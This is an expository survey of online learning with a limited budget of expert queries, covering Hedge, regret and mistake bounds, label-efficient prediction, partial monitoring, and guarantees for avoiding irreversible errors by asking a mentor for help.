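# Learning with a limited number of expert queries: regret bounds and safety guarantees

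## The prediction game, regret, and what a query reveals

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory concerned with learners that must act while they are still learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, the learner responds to each, and every response counts towards the final score, with no training period beforehand. In the textbook version, the learner sees the right answer after every round. In practice, a person usually has to supply it, by reading the scan, checking the translation or taking the wheel, and that person's time is scarce. The questions are how much worse the learner does if it can request the right answer in only k of T rounds, and whether it can still avoid errors that nobody can repair.

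*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), a textbook on the subject, traces the mathematics of the prediction game to work by Blackwell, Hannan and Robbins in the 1950s on repeated decisions. The book's basic model is a game between a learner and an environment, with N experts advising the learner. An expert is any source of recommendations, such as a person, a program, or a fixed policy that maps inputs to actions. Each round has three steps.

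1. An input arrives and every expert recommends an action.
2. The learner picks its own action.
3. The environment reveals the correct answer (the label), and the learner and each expert incur a loss between 0 and 1.

The model contains no assumption about where the labels come from. They may be random, or chosen by an adversary who has seen all the learner's earlier actions. No learner can guarantee a small total loss in this setting, because none can beat chance when the labels are coin tosses. The guarantees therefore bound regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero and the learner ends up doing about as well as the best expert. For example, if the best expert is wrong 30% of the time, the learner's long-run error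 rate will also be about 30%.

### Hedge

A learner that always follows whichever expert is ahead can do much worse than either expert. Suppose two experts err in alternate rounds. With an unlucky start, the expert in the lead is always the one about to err, so the learner is wrong almost every time while each expert is wrong only half the time. Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997, addresses this by randomizing its choice. It gives each expert the weight e^(−ηL), where L is that expert's total loss so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. It then follows one expert, drawn with probability proportional to weight.

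In this example, three experts, A, B and C, each start with weight 1. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so each error halves the weight of the expert who made it.

| Round | Chance of following A, B, C | Wrong this round | Learner's expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | B and C | 2/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | C | 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 |
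| 3 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | A and C | 5/7 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 |
| 4 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | B | 4/9 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 |

The learner's expected loss adds up to about 2.08. Expert A, the best of the three, lost 1, so the expected regret is about 1.08.

The general bound comes from squeezing the total weight W between two estimates. It starts at N, and after T rounds it is at least the weight of the best expert alone, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. From the other side, each round multiplies the total weight by an average of e^(−η·loss) over the experts, taken with the learner's own probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard estimate for such averages, caps that factor at e^(−η·(expected loss) + η²/8). Taking logarithms over all T rounds gives

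−ηL* − ln N ≤ ln(W after T rounds) − ln N ≤ −η·(learner's expected loss) + η²T/8,

and rearranging the two ends gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

In the small run the right-hand side is 1.93, which is above 1.08. The best choice, η = √(8 ln N / T), turns the bound into √((T/2) ln N). For 10,000 rounds, this is about 74 with three experts and 186 with a thousand, so the bound grows slowly with the number of experts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no algorithm can improve on this in general, even by a constant factor, once T and N are large. These results assume that the learner sees every label. Label-efficient prediction is the study of how the √T changes when most labels stay hidden.

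### When some policy is always right

Regret is much lower when the problem is realizable, meaning that one of the N experts in the learner's policy class is correct in every round. The learner can then discard each expert at its first error and follow the majority of those that remain. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are wrong too and are discarded, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however many rounds there are.

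Realizability is a strong assumption for predicting the world but a milder one for imitating a mentor, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If the "correct answer" means what the mentor would do, the mentor's policy is always correct, however poor it is. Realizability then requires only that the mentor's policy be in the class the learner considers.

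Counting policies does not help when the class is infinite. Take thresholds on the interval [0, 1], where each policy has a cut-off a and answers 1 for inputs at or above a, and 0 below it. An adversary presents the input 1/2, waits for the learner's answer and declares the opposite correct. Half of the interval still holds cut-offs consistent with that label, so the adversary presents the midpoint of that half and continues in the same way. The learner is wrong in every round, yet after any number of rounds some threshold fits all the labels.

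The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. *A Unified Characterization of Private Learnability via Graph Theory* (2023) defines it using complete binary trees with an input at each node and branches for the answers 0 and 1. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from root to leaf matches some policy in the class. For thresholds, *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree from midpoints, as above, and since every interval has a midpoint, the dimension is infinite. Littlestone proved in 1988 that if the dimension is a finite number d, a learner can make at most d mistakes in a realizable problem. The learner splits the remaining policies by their answer to the current input and predicts the answer whose part has the larger dimension. The two parts cannot both keep the full dimension, because joining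 their trees under the current input would make a deeper tree than the class allows, so each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least one.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of answers. For thresholds it is one, because a single input can get either answer, but no threshold gives a 1 to the smaller of two inputs and a 0 to the larger. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, and a finite VC dimension is enough for learning when inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

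The smooth adversary falls between random inputs and a full adversary. In each round it chooses a distribution, from which the input is drawn at random. No set of inputs may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution, which limits how concentrated the chosen distribution can be. At σ = 1 the inputs are drawn from the baseline itself, and as σ approaches zero the adversary regains its full power. Thresholds become learnable because the adversary can rarely keep placing inputs in the disputed interval. After ten rounds of the midpoint game, for example, that interval has length 1/1024, so with σ = 0.1 and a uniform baseline, the next input lands there with a probability of at most about 1%.

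*Online Learning* (2011) set out this smoothed version of the game, and *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) showed that a finite VC dimension is enough even if the adversary adapts its distributions to earlier rounds. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives the regret as order √(T·d·log(T/σ)), where d is now the VC dimension. In the realizable case, Plaut and colleagues prove a bound of order d log T + 1/σ. Later guarantees for agents with a mentor use this logarithmic bound or Littlestone's d, because the √T of plain Hedge is too large for them.

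### What a query returns, and when

When expert labels are limited, the learner must also decide in each round whether to query. Models differ in what a query reveals and when, and the timing matters more than it may seem.

In label-efficient prediction, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi define it, the learner acts first and may then request the label. Because the loss function is known, the learner can compute every expert's loss and its own from one label. Without a query, it sees none of these losses, not even its own. A query helps only in later rounds, because the learner has already incurred the current round's loss.

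In other models, the answer arrives before the learner acts, so the learner can copy it. In round 3 of the table, the learner queries after acting, so its expected loss stays at 5/7 and the query only updates the weights. A query beforehand would have cut the loss to zero, one less than the loss of expert A, who was wrong that round.

A query to a mentor also comes before the action, but it gives less information than a label. The mentor shows what it would do in the current situation, but not how good that action is or how bad the alternatives are. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the learner never observes its rewards, so these demonstrations are its only feedback. Copying the mentor guarantees only that the learner does no worse than the mentor in that round, and the mentor may be mistaken.

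The budget k can mean either a hard cap on queries or the expected number of queries of a learner that decides at random when to query. A learner that queries with probability k/T in each round, with T = 10,000 and k = 100, makes 100 queries on average but exceeds 100 in almost half of all runs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi convert one budget into the other by lowering the probability to (k − √(2k ln(4/δ)))/T, which keeps the chance of exceeding k below δ/4. With δ = 0.05, this lowers the expected number of queries from 100 to about 70. With a million rounds and k = 10,000, the expected number falls only to about 9,700, so the correction matters little for large budgets.

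For learners that query by some more complicated rule, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a cruder conversion. If the expected number of queries is at most g, they cap the learner at √(gT) queries. By Markov's inequality, the learner reaches the cap with probability at most √(g/T), which vanishes as T grows if g is sublinear in T. They conclude that the choice between an expected budget and a hard cap doesn't affect whether their safety guarantee is achievable. The hard cap can be much larger, though. With a million rounds and 1,000 expected queries, it is about 31,600.

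### Why sublinear regret is not safety

A sublinear regret bound limits average regret, but it doesn't limit the damage from any one error, and it lets the number of errors grow without end as long as they become rarer. It is therefore a reasonable measure of success for a spam filter but a poor one for a surgical robot.

Suppose that an error is fatal and that the learner makes one with the same small probability in each of T = 10,000 rounds. If that probability is 1/√T, or 1%, the average loss goes to zero as T grows, so the learner succeeds by the usual standard. But its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Lowering the probability to 1/T gives one expected fatal error for any T, and a survival chance of about 37%. Survival becomes likely only when the probability falls faster than 1/T. At one in a million per round, for example, the chance is 99%.

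For this reason Plaut, Zhu and Russell ask for subconstant regret, where the total, and not only the average, goes to zero as T grows. The total is smaller for longer horizons because a learner that knows it will face a million rounds sets its parameters more cautiously from the start than one that will face a thousand. Within a single run, losses still add up, so the total cannot shrink from one round to the next.

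None of the bounds above is subconstant. Hedge can have regret of order √T even when every label is available, and even Littlestone's learner may make d mistakes, any of which could be fatal. Driving total regret to zero requires either fewer mistakes than these algorithms can guarantee or a way to make each mistake less harmful. The known results take the second approach by assuming local generalization, which means that the mentor's answer for one input remains nearly right for similar inputs.

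In the example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", a single mistake is permanent. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high for ever (say 1), and the other leads to Hell, where it is low for ever (say 0). The agent can't observe anything that distinguishes the two actions. Suppose there are two possible worlds that differ only in which action is the good one. Whatever probabilities the agent uses for its first move, in at least one of these worlds it goes to Hell with a probability of at least one half. A reference policy that goes to Heaven then earns 1 in every later round while the agent earns nothing, a regret of T − 1. The expected regret in the worse of the two worlds is thus at least (T − 1)/2, which is linear in T. Trial and error teaches the agent which action was right only after it can no longer switch.

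Regret in the basic prediction game does not measure this failure, because it scores the learner and the experts on the same sequence of inputs. Once the agent is in Hell, all actions are equally bad, so no expert placed in the same state does better, and the agent's regret from then on is zero. Measuring the loss requires comparing the agent with a reference that has followed its own path from the start. Most work on learning in such environments avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because it periodically returns to its starting state, or by giving it enough knowledge in advance to stay out of Hell.

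A single query to a mentor in the first round also solves the problem, provided that the agent gets the answer before it acts. After that, the answer is worthless. Its value also depends on the mentor. If the mentor would have entered Hell, the agent follows it there and still has zero regret, because regret is measured against the mentor.

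## Asking at random: label-efficient prediction

The study of label-efficient prediction began with a special case in which one of the N experts is always right. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) was motivated by tasks such as text classification, where documents are plentiful but labeling them correctly takes a human expert's time. In its model, all answers are 0 or 1. In each round the learner predicts, then decides whether to ask for the label, and it tries to make few mistakes over T rounds with k labels. An error doesn't count as a mistake if the learner asks for the label in that round, because it could have waited for the answer before acting. Counting these errors would add at most k to the total.

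Each label eliminates the experts who contradict it. A learner that asks for a label whenever the surviving experts disagree therefore makes no mistakes, but it may need N − 1 labels. An adversary can force it to request that many by having one expert dissent in each round and declaring the majority right whenever the learner asks, so that each label eliminates only one expert. If the learner stops asking too early, the adversary makes the dissenter right from then on, and a learner that follows the majority is wrong in every remaining round. With fewer than N − 1 labels, the number of mistakes must therefore grow with T.

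Helmbold and Panizza give a lower bound on this growth for budgets of k ≤ N/3 labels. Their adversary divides the T rounds into 3k equal blocks, has a different expert dissent in each block, and picks the perfect expert at random from these 3k dissenters. The learner can request only a third of a label per block on average, so with probability at least 2/3 it requests no labels in the block where the dissenter is right. If it follows the majority, it is wrong in all T/(3k) rounds of that block. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least 2T/(9k).

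A simple learner comes close to this. It follows the majority of the surviving experts and, when they disagree, asks for the label with probability k/T. Each time it is wrong and also asks, at least half of the survivors drop out, which can happen at most log₂ N times. Since it asks for the label in only a fraction k/T of the rounds where it errs, on average, it makes about T/k errors for each one it learns from. Its expected number of errors is therefore at most (T/k) log₂ N, or ((T − k)/k) log₂ N if errors in queried rounds are not counted. Asking more often when the survivors are evenly split, and less often when only a few disagree with the majority, lowers the bound somewhat.

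### The game with a fixed number of labels

When the learner can request at most k labels, the problem becomes a finite game against an adversary who chooses the advice and the labels as play proceeds. The state of the game consists of the number of surviving experts, the number of rounds left and the number of labels left. Helmbold and Panizza solve the game by working backwards from the last round.

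Suppose a learner has three experts, A, B and C, and can query one label in ten rounds. Until the query, A disagrees with B and C in every round, and the learner follows B and C. If A is the perfect expert, the learner is wrong in every round before the query and right in every round after it. If A is not perfect, the learner makes no mistakes before the query, but the query rules out neither B nor C. The adversary then makes B and C disagree in every remaining round, and the learner can only choose between them at random.

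| Round of the query | Mistakes if A is perfect | Expected mistakes if B or C is perfect | Optimal chance of asking in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 10/55 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7/55 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.5 | 4/55 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 1/55 |

Always asking in round 4 leads to 3 mistakes in either case, but an adversary who knows the schedule can raise the expected total to 6. The adversary makes A right in the first three rounds and then has C dissent, wrongly, in round 4. The label eliminates only C, so the learner, which has already made 3 mistakes, must toss a coin in each of six more rounds and can expect 3 further mistakes.

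The optimal learner chooses at random when to ask for its one label. With t rounds left and the label unused, it asks with probability 2/(t + 1), which rises from 2/11 in the first round to 1 in the last. The right-hand column of the table gives the resulting probability that the query falls in each round. Averaged over when the query falls, the expected number of mistakes is exactly 3 whether or not A is perfect. The learner can't do better, because if an adversary picks the perfect expert at random so that A is perfect with probability 1/3, every row of the table averages 3 mistakes.

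For T rounds the same calculation gives (T − 1)/3 mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza prove that the value of the game is always a constant times T − k, the number of rounds beyond the budget. The constant depends only on N and k. They found no formula for it, but the learner can compute a table of about N² values once and then play optimally. If N is at least 2^(k+1), the constant is 1/2, the same as guessing. For example, with 1,024 experts and nine labels, the adversary can split the survivors evenly at each query and still have two left when the labels run out.

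An optimal learner needs almost no randomness in its predictions. It follows the majority of the survivors unless they are evenly split or it has run out of labels, and it randomizes its queries to protect itself against the adversary.

### When no expert is perfect

A learner can't eliminate an expert for a single error if every expert sometimes errs. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) extended the model to this case, where the goal is low regret against the best expert, by combining Hedge with a biased coin. In the textbook version by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, each round has four steps.

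1. The learner draws an expert with probability proportional to weight and follows it.
2. It tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p = k/T.
3. On heads, it requests the label, works out every expert's loss, and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η·loss/p).
4. On tails, it leaves all weights unchanged.

Dividing by p compensates for the rounds without a query. If p = 1/100, the learner records an expert's error as a loss of 100 when it sees the error and as zero when it doesn't. The average of this estimate is p·(loss/p) + (1 − p)·0, which equals the true loss, so the estimate is unbiased. This technique is called importance weighting. The coin has to be independent of everything else in the round, because an adversary that could predict the queries could make a bad expert look perfect in exactly those rounds.

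The estimate is noisy, however, because it jumps between 0 and values as large as 1/p. The regret bound shows what this noise costs. The proof follows the one for Hedge, with estimated losses in place of true ones, and only the estimate for a single round changes. Let x be an expert's estimated loss in that round. Then e^(−ηx) is at most 1 − ηx + η²x²/2, and since x is at most 1/p, x² is at most x/p. Each round therefore multiplies the total weight by at most

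e^(−ηm + η²m/(2p)),

where m is the average of the estimated losses under the learner's own probabilities. Taking logarithms, summing over the rounds and averaging over the coin tosses turns the estimated losses back into true ones. The learner's total loss can't exceed T, so

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/(2p).

Hedge with every label has ηT/8 as its last term, so the main change is the division by p. With p = k/T, the best learning rate is η = √(2k ln N)/T, and the bound becomes

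expected regret ≤ T√(2 ln N / k).

The bound per round is √(2 ln N / k), which doesn't depend on T. The number of labels acts like the sample size in an opinion poll, where accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly on the size of the country. By this bound, the learner needs about 138,000 labels to come within one percentage point of the best of a thousand experts, whether there are a million rounds or a billion.

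These are averages over the coin tosses, and a single run can turn out worse. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if the learner uses the slightly lower query probability that enforces a hard cap, then with probability at least 1 − δ it makes at most k queries and has regret at most 2T√(ln N / k) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / k). The rate is the same, but the constants are much larger. For a million rounds, a thousand experts, k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 254,000, while the bound on expected regret is about 37,000.

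A variant of the algorithm keeps following the same expert until the next query. It changes experts at most once per label, which is useful if switching carries a penalty. It has the same bound on expected regret, provided the adversary fixes its sequence in advance.

### Why a cleverer choice of rounds doesn't help

The lower bound shows that, in the worst case, the learner can't do better than asking at random by choosing more informative rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider two experts, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. A biased coin generates the labels, giving one answer with probability 1/2 + ε and the other with probability 1/2 − ε, and the learner doesn't know which answer is more likely. Every round is equally informative, so it makes no difference which ones the learner queries.

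The authors set ε = 1/(4√k). With k = 10,000, the more common answer then has a probability of 50.25%. Among 10,000 labels it should appear about 5,025 times, only 25 more than half, while the count typically varies by about 50 through chance alone. Even after using its whole budget, the learner is therefore wrong about the direction of the bias with a probability of at least 0.28. Predicting the rarer answer raises the chance of error by 2ε, so over T rounds the expected regret is at least

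2ε × 0.28 × T = 0.14 T/√k.

For N experts, the proof assigns each round at random to one of log₂ N separate puzzles of this kind. A label helps with only one of them, so each puzzle receives about k/log₂ N labels, and the lower bound rises to order T√(log₂ N / k). No algorithm can therefore improve on the coin-tossing learner's rate by more than a constant factor. With two experts, a million rounds and 10,000 queries, the lower bound is 1,400 and the upper bound is about 11,800, roughly eight times as large.

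The proof depends on the learner acting before it sees the label. If a query instead reveals the best action before the learner acts, *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a regret of order T² ln N / k², which is lower for large k.

### How few queries are enough

For a known horizon T, average regret goes to zero as T grows if k also grows without limit, however slowly. A learner that doesn't know the horizon needs a few more queries. The usual standard in this case is Hannan consistency, meaning that average regret goes to zero with probability one as the game continues. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that a learner can achieve this with a number of queries that grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

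The textbook proof divides time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and restarts the algorithm in each, so T rounds contain about log₂ T epochs. The average regret within an epoch depends on the number of labels and not on the epoch's length, so a late epoch needs hardly more labels than an early one. The number of labels per epoch has to grow a little faster than the logarithm of the epoch's index, so that the bounds fail in only finitely many epochs. Multiplying the number of epochs by the number of labels per epoch gives the condition that the query count grows faster than log T · log log T.

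This guarantee is weak in practice. For a million rounds, log₂ T · log₂ log₂ T is about 86. With 86 labels and a thousand experts, the bound on average regret is 0.40 per round, which rules out very little when the largest possible loss is 1. The total regret also grows almost linearly with T, whereas safety requires it to be subconstant.

### Turning any algorithm into a label-efficient one

Despite the division by p, the forecaster just runs Hedge on the queried rounds as if those k rounds were the whole game. With the learning rate above, η/p equals √(2 ln N / k), so a queried error multiplies an expert's weight by a factor that doesn't depend on T.

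Plaut and colleagues generalize this observation from Hedge to any algorithm that normally sees every label. Their learner keeps a record of the queried rounds only. In each round it takes the action that the original algorithm would take given that record, and then queries with probability k/T. If the original algorithm guarantees a regret of at most R(T) over T rounds, the new one makes k queries on average and guarantees

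expected regret ≤ (T/k) · R(k).

On the queried rounds, the original algorithm plays an ordinary full-feedback game of about k rounds, so its regret there is about R(k). The number of queries varies, but this can't increase the average regret bound if R is concave, meaning that its growth never speeds up as the game gets longer. The bounds √T, log T and a constant are all concave.

The second step extends the result to the rounds without a query. The learner acts before it tosses the coin, so a queried round is no different on average from any other. Each round is queried with probability k/T, so the expected regret over the queried rounds is exactly k/T of the expected regret over all rounds. Multiplying by T/k recovers the total. Most of the formal proof verifies that the queried rounds form a legitimate game, since the adversary may react to earlier queries. The paper also shows that if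 the original adversary is smooth, the adversary in the shorter game is equally smooth.

Hedge with its learning rate set for k rounds has R(k) = √((k/2) ln N), so the reduction gives a bound of T√(ln N / (2k)). This is half the textbook bound, and the algorithm is the same as the textbook's except that its learning rate is twice as large.

The reduction gives a stronger regret bound when some policy in the learner's class is always right. Littlestone's learner makes at most d mistakes however long the game lasts, so R(k) = d and the regret with k queries is at most dT/k. Against a smooth adversary, Plaut and colleagues obtain a bound of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ), where d is now the VC dimension. In both cases the regret falls roughly as 1/k. Without a perfect policy, it falls only as 1/√k, because R(k) is of order √k.

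The table compares the two cases for T = 1,000,000 and N = 1,000. The right-hand column uses R(k) = log₂ N, the mistake bound for a learner that follows the majority of the surviving experts. A class with Littlestone dimension 10 gives almost the same numbers.

| Queries k | Regret bound with no perfect expert, T√(2 ln N / k) | Regret bound with a perfect expert, (T/k) log₂ N |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3,717 | 10 |
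| 100,000 | 11,754 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 37,169 | 997 |
| 1,000 | 117,539 | 9,966 |

Cutting the budget by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by about 3.2 without a perfect expert and by 10 with one. The bound for the realizable case therefore grows faster, but it starts so much lower that it stays smaller throughout the table. With 1,000 queries, it allows errors in about 1% of rounds, while the other bound allows an excess error rate of almost 12%. If each query adds to the learner's loss instead of counting against a budget, the learner has to balance queries against prediction errors, and the best achievable regret without a perfect expert is generally of order T^(2/3).

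The learner in the right-hand column asks at random, which is wasteful for a small class. If one of a thousand experts is perfect, a learner that asks only when the experts not yet ruled out disagree needs at most 999 labels and makes at most 9 errors, including those in queried rounds. With 1,000 labels, random asking has a bound of 9,966 errors because nearly all of its queries fall in rounds where the label may provide no new information.

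For large classes, however, the T/k rate can be unavoidable. Consider policies that answer 1 for one particular input and 0 for all others. A learner that sees every label makes at most one mistake, because the first 1 identifies the policy, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. Yet Helmbold and Panizza's block construction needs only policies of this kind. With a million rounds, 10,000 queries and at least 30,000 such policies, a learner that follows the majority makes at least 22 mistakes on average, however it chooses its queries. The reduction guarantees at most 100. So even with a simple class of policies, a learner still needs frequent queries if the informative inputs are rare and look no different from the rest beforehand.

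### Losses that are small or vary little

Between a perfect expert and an arbitrary one lies the common case of an expert who is nearly always right. If the best expert's total loss is L*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound of order

√(T L* ln(NT) / k) + T ln(NT) / k.

When L* is zero, only the second term remains, and the rate is again T/k up to a logarithm. The improvement can also be large when the best expert is imperfect. Suppose the best of a thousand experts errs once every thousand rounds, so that L* = 1,000 over a million rounds. With 10,000 queries, the expression is about 3,500, ignoring constant factors, compared with 37,000 in the table.

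Low variation in the losses can help in a similar way, even if the losses are high. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, measure this variation by Q*, the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between the best expert's loss and that expert's average loss. If the best expert loses 0.3 in every round, Q* = 0. Their algorithm forecasts each expert's loss from a sample of past observations and applies importance weighting only to the difference between the observed loss and the forecast. This keeps the estimate unbiased and stops it from jumping by up to 1/p when the forecast is nearly right. The regret is of order √(Q* T ln N / k), where the ordinary bound has T in place of Q*.

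The gain depends on the kind of loss. If answers are either right or wrong and the best expert errs 30% of the time, Q* is 0.21T and the bound falls by only about half. The gain is much larger when experts' losses are graded and stay near a steady average. Mitra and Gopalan also prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm can improve how regret depends on variation and the number of queries.

The paper's main bound requires (k/T)·Q* to be at least 1,458 N² ln(NT), which limits its use for small budgets. In the paper's example of the benefit, Q* and k are both near √T, and the regret is of order √T instead of the ordinary T^(3/4). But (k/T)·Q* is then only about 1, so the condition fails. The more general form of the theorem still gives √T, but multiplied by about 162 N ln(NT). For two experts and a million rounds, this bound is 4.7 million, more than the largest possible loss, while the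 ordinary bound is about 37,000. The paper's second algorithm avoids the condition, but its bound depends on the variation of all the experts' losses, not just the best expert's.

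## Paying for each label: partial monitoring

In many applications, the learner decides how many queries to buy rather than being given a fixed number in advance. Each query has a price c, measured in prediction errors. For example, if an expert's opinion costs ten dollars and an error costs five, then c = 2.

The regret bound for random asking turns this price into a budget. With k labels, expected regret and the price of the labels together come to at most

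ck + T√(2 ln N / k).

The first term grows with k and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best budget,

k = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3),

and a total of 3ck, or 3(cT² ln N / 2)^(1/3). The total is of order T^(2/3), with one third going on labels and two thirds on prediction errors. The table gives the numbers for a million rounds and a thousand experts.

| Price c of a label | Best number of labels | Bound on the total |
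|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 325,700 | 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 70,200 | 21,000 |
| 1 | 15,100 | 45,300 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 97,700 |

When labels become ten times as expensive, the learner should buy about 4.6 times fewer, and the total cost only slightly more than doubles. Buying twice or half the best number of labels raises the bound by at most 14%, so the exact number matters little.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the price implied by a fixed budget of k labels. This price is the amount by which one more label would lower the regret bound, T√(2 ln N) / (2k^(3/2)). In the same example, another label is worth up to 59 errors to a learner with 1,000 labels, but only 0.06 to a learner with 100,000.

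No algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate when every label adds to the learner's loss, because regret with k labels is at least of order T/√k. But the rate changes if the learner can get information in other ways. Partial monitoring is the general theory of how regret depends on what each action reveals.

### A game in two matrices

A finite partial monitoring game consists of two matrices, each with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. The loss matrix gives the loss of each action under each outcome, and the feedback matrix gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices. In each round the adversary picks an outcome and the learner picks an action, but the learner sees only the signal, not the outcome or its own loss. Regret compares the learner's loss with that of the best single action.

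*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates this with a spam filter that can predict "spam", predict "not spam", or ask for the true label. Here are both matrices.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "spam" | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Predict "not spam" | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Ask | c | c | "spam" | "not spam" |

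This is a small label-efficient game, with the two constant predictions as its experts. Suppose a share s of the messages is spam. The average loss per round is then 1 − s for always predicting "spam", s for always predicting "not spam", and c for asking. The better of the two predictions has an average loss of at most 1/2, so asking is never the best action if c is above 1/2. In that case, Lattimore and Szepesvári give a regret of order T^(2/3). If c is positive but at most 1/2, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If c is zero, the learner can ask in every round and have no regret.

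The rate depends on the price here because asking replaces the prediction. In the calculation at the start of this section, the learner still made a prediction and also paid c, so a query always added to its loss, however small c was. In matrix form, that situation would have two rows in place of the "ask" row, each combining a prediction with buying a label. Neither would ever be the best action, and the rate would be T^(2/3) at any positive price.

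The lower regret rate for small c can still require many queries. If c = 1/4 and half of all messages are spam, a prediction has an average loss of 1/2 and a query has a loss of 1/4. The best single action is then to query every time, and a learner with low regret does so in nearly every round.

*Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses this game to show how an algorithm can benefit from asking for a label when asking adds little loss. Suppose Hedge assigns probability 50% to predicting "spam", 40% to predicting "not spam", and 10% to asking. Moving 40 percentage points from each prediction to asking leaves 10% for "spam" and 90% for asking. This lowers the expected loss by 0.2 whether or not the email is spam, and makes the learner nine times as likely to see the label. The paper's algorithm makes adjustments of this kind by solving an optimization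 problem in each round.

### Neighbouring actions and observability

The classification of these games depends on which actions the learner must compare, and what it has to play to compare them. For any long-run mix of outcomes, some action has the lowest average loss. Two actions are neighbours if the sets of mixes for which they are best share a border, so that a small change in the mix can change which of them is better. (With many outcomes, the border must have just one dimension fewer than the space of mixes, so meeting at a corner may not be enough.)

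In the spam game, the mix is a single number, the share of spam. When c is above 1/2, "not spam" is best if the share is below 1/2 and "spam" is best if it is above 1/2, so the two predictions are neighbours. When c = 1/4, asking is best for shares between 1/4 and 3/4, so asking is a neighbour of both predictions, and the two predictions are no longer neighbours of each other.

A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours by combining signals from any of its actions. Formally, the learner must be able to assign a number to each action and signal pair so that, for every outcome, the numbers for the signals it produces across all actions add up to the loss difference. In the spam game, assigning −1 to the answer "spam", +1 to "not spam", and zero to everything else gives the loss of predicting "spam" minus the loss of predicting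 "not spam". Importance weighting then corrects for the rounds in which the learner doesn't ask.

Local observability is stricter because the learner must make the estimate using only the two neighbours or other actions whose losses are a weighted average of theirs. For example, asking counts as local at c = 1/2, where its loss is the average of the two predictions' losses, but not when c is above 1/2.

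This matters because neighbours have nearly the same loss when it is hard to tell which is better. If their losses differ by ε per round, finding the better one takes about 1/ε² informative rounds. When the learner can get this information by playing the two actions themselves, each of these rounds adds at most ε to its regret, for a total of about 1/ε. It can also ignore the difference, which adds at most εT. The worst case is ε = 1/√T, where both amounts equal √T. If each informative round instead adds a fixed amount, such as one error, the regret is the smaller of 1/ε² and εT. The worst case is then ε = T^(−1/3), with a regret of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the worst-case regrets are 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring constant factors.

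### Four possible growth rates

The classification theorem shows that minimax regret in any game with finitely many actions and outcomes can grow in only four ways. Minimax regret is the regret of the best algorithm against the worst sequence of outcomes.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for every mix of outcomes | 0 | Spam filter with free queries |
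| Easy | Locally observable | Order √T, up to logarithms | Full information, bandits, apple tasting |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | Order T^(2/3) | Label-efficient prediction with c > 1/2, dynamic pricing |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Linear in T | Two predictions and no feedback |

With full information, every action reveals the outcome, so the learner can compare any two actions whatever it plays. In a bandit game, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. It must play both of two neighbouring actions to compare them, but it needs no third action, so the game is locally observable.

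In apple tasting, only one of two actions reveals the outcome. A grower can find out whether an apple is good by tasting it, but then can't sell it. Tasting a good apple and selling a bad one each incur a loss of 1. Banks face the same problem when they lend, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Unlike the high-loss query in the spam game, tasting is the right action whenever the apple is bad. When the grower is unsure which action is better on average, tasting adds little loss compared with selling, so the regret is of order √T even though selling reveals nothing.

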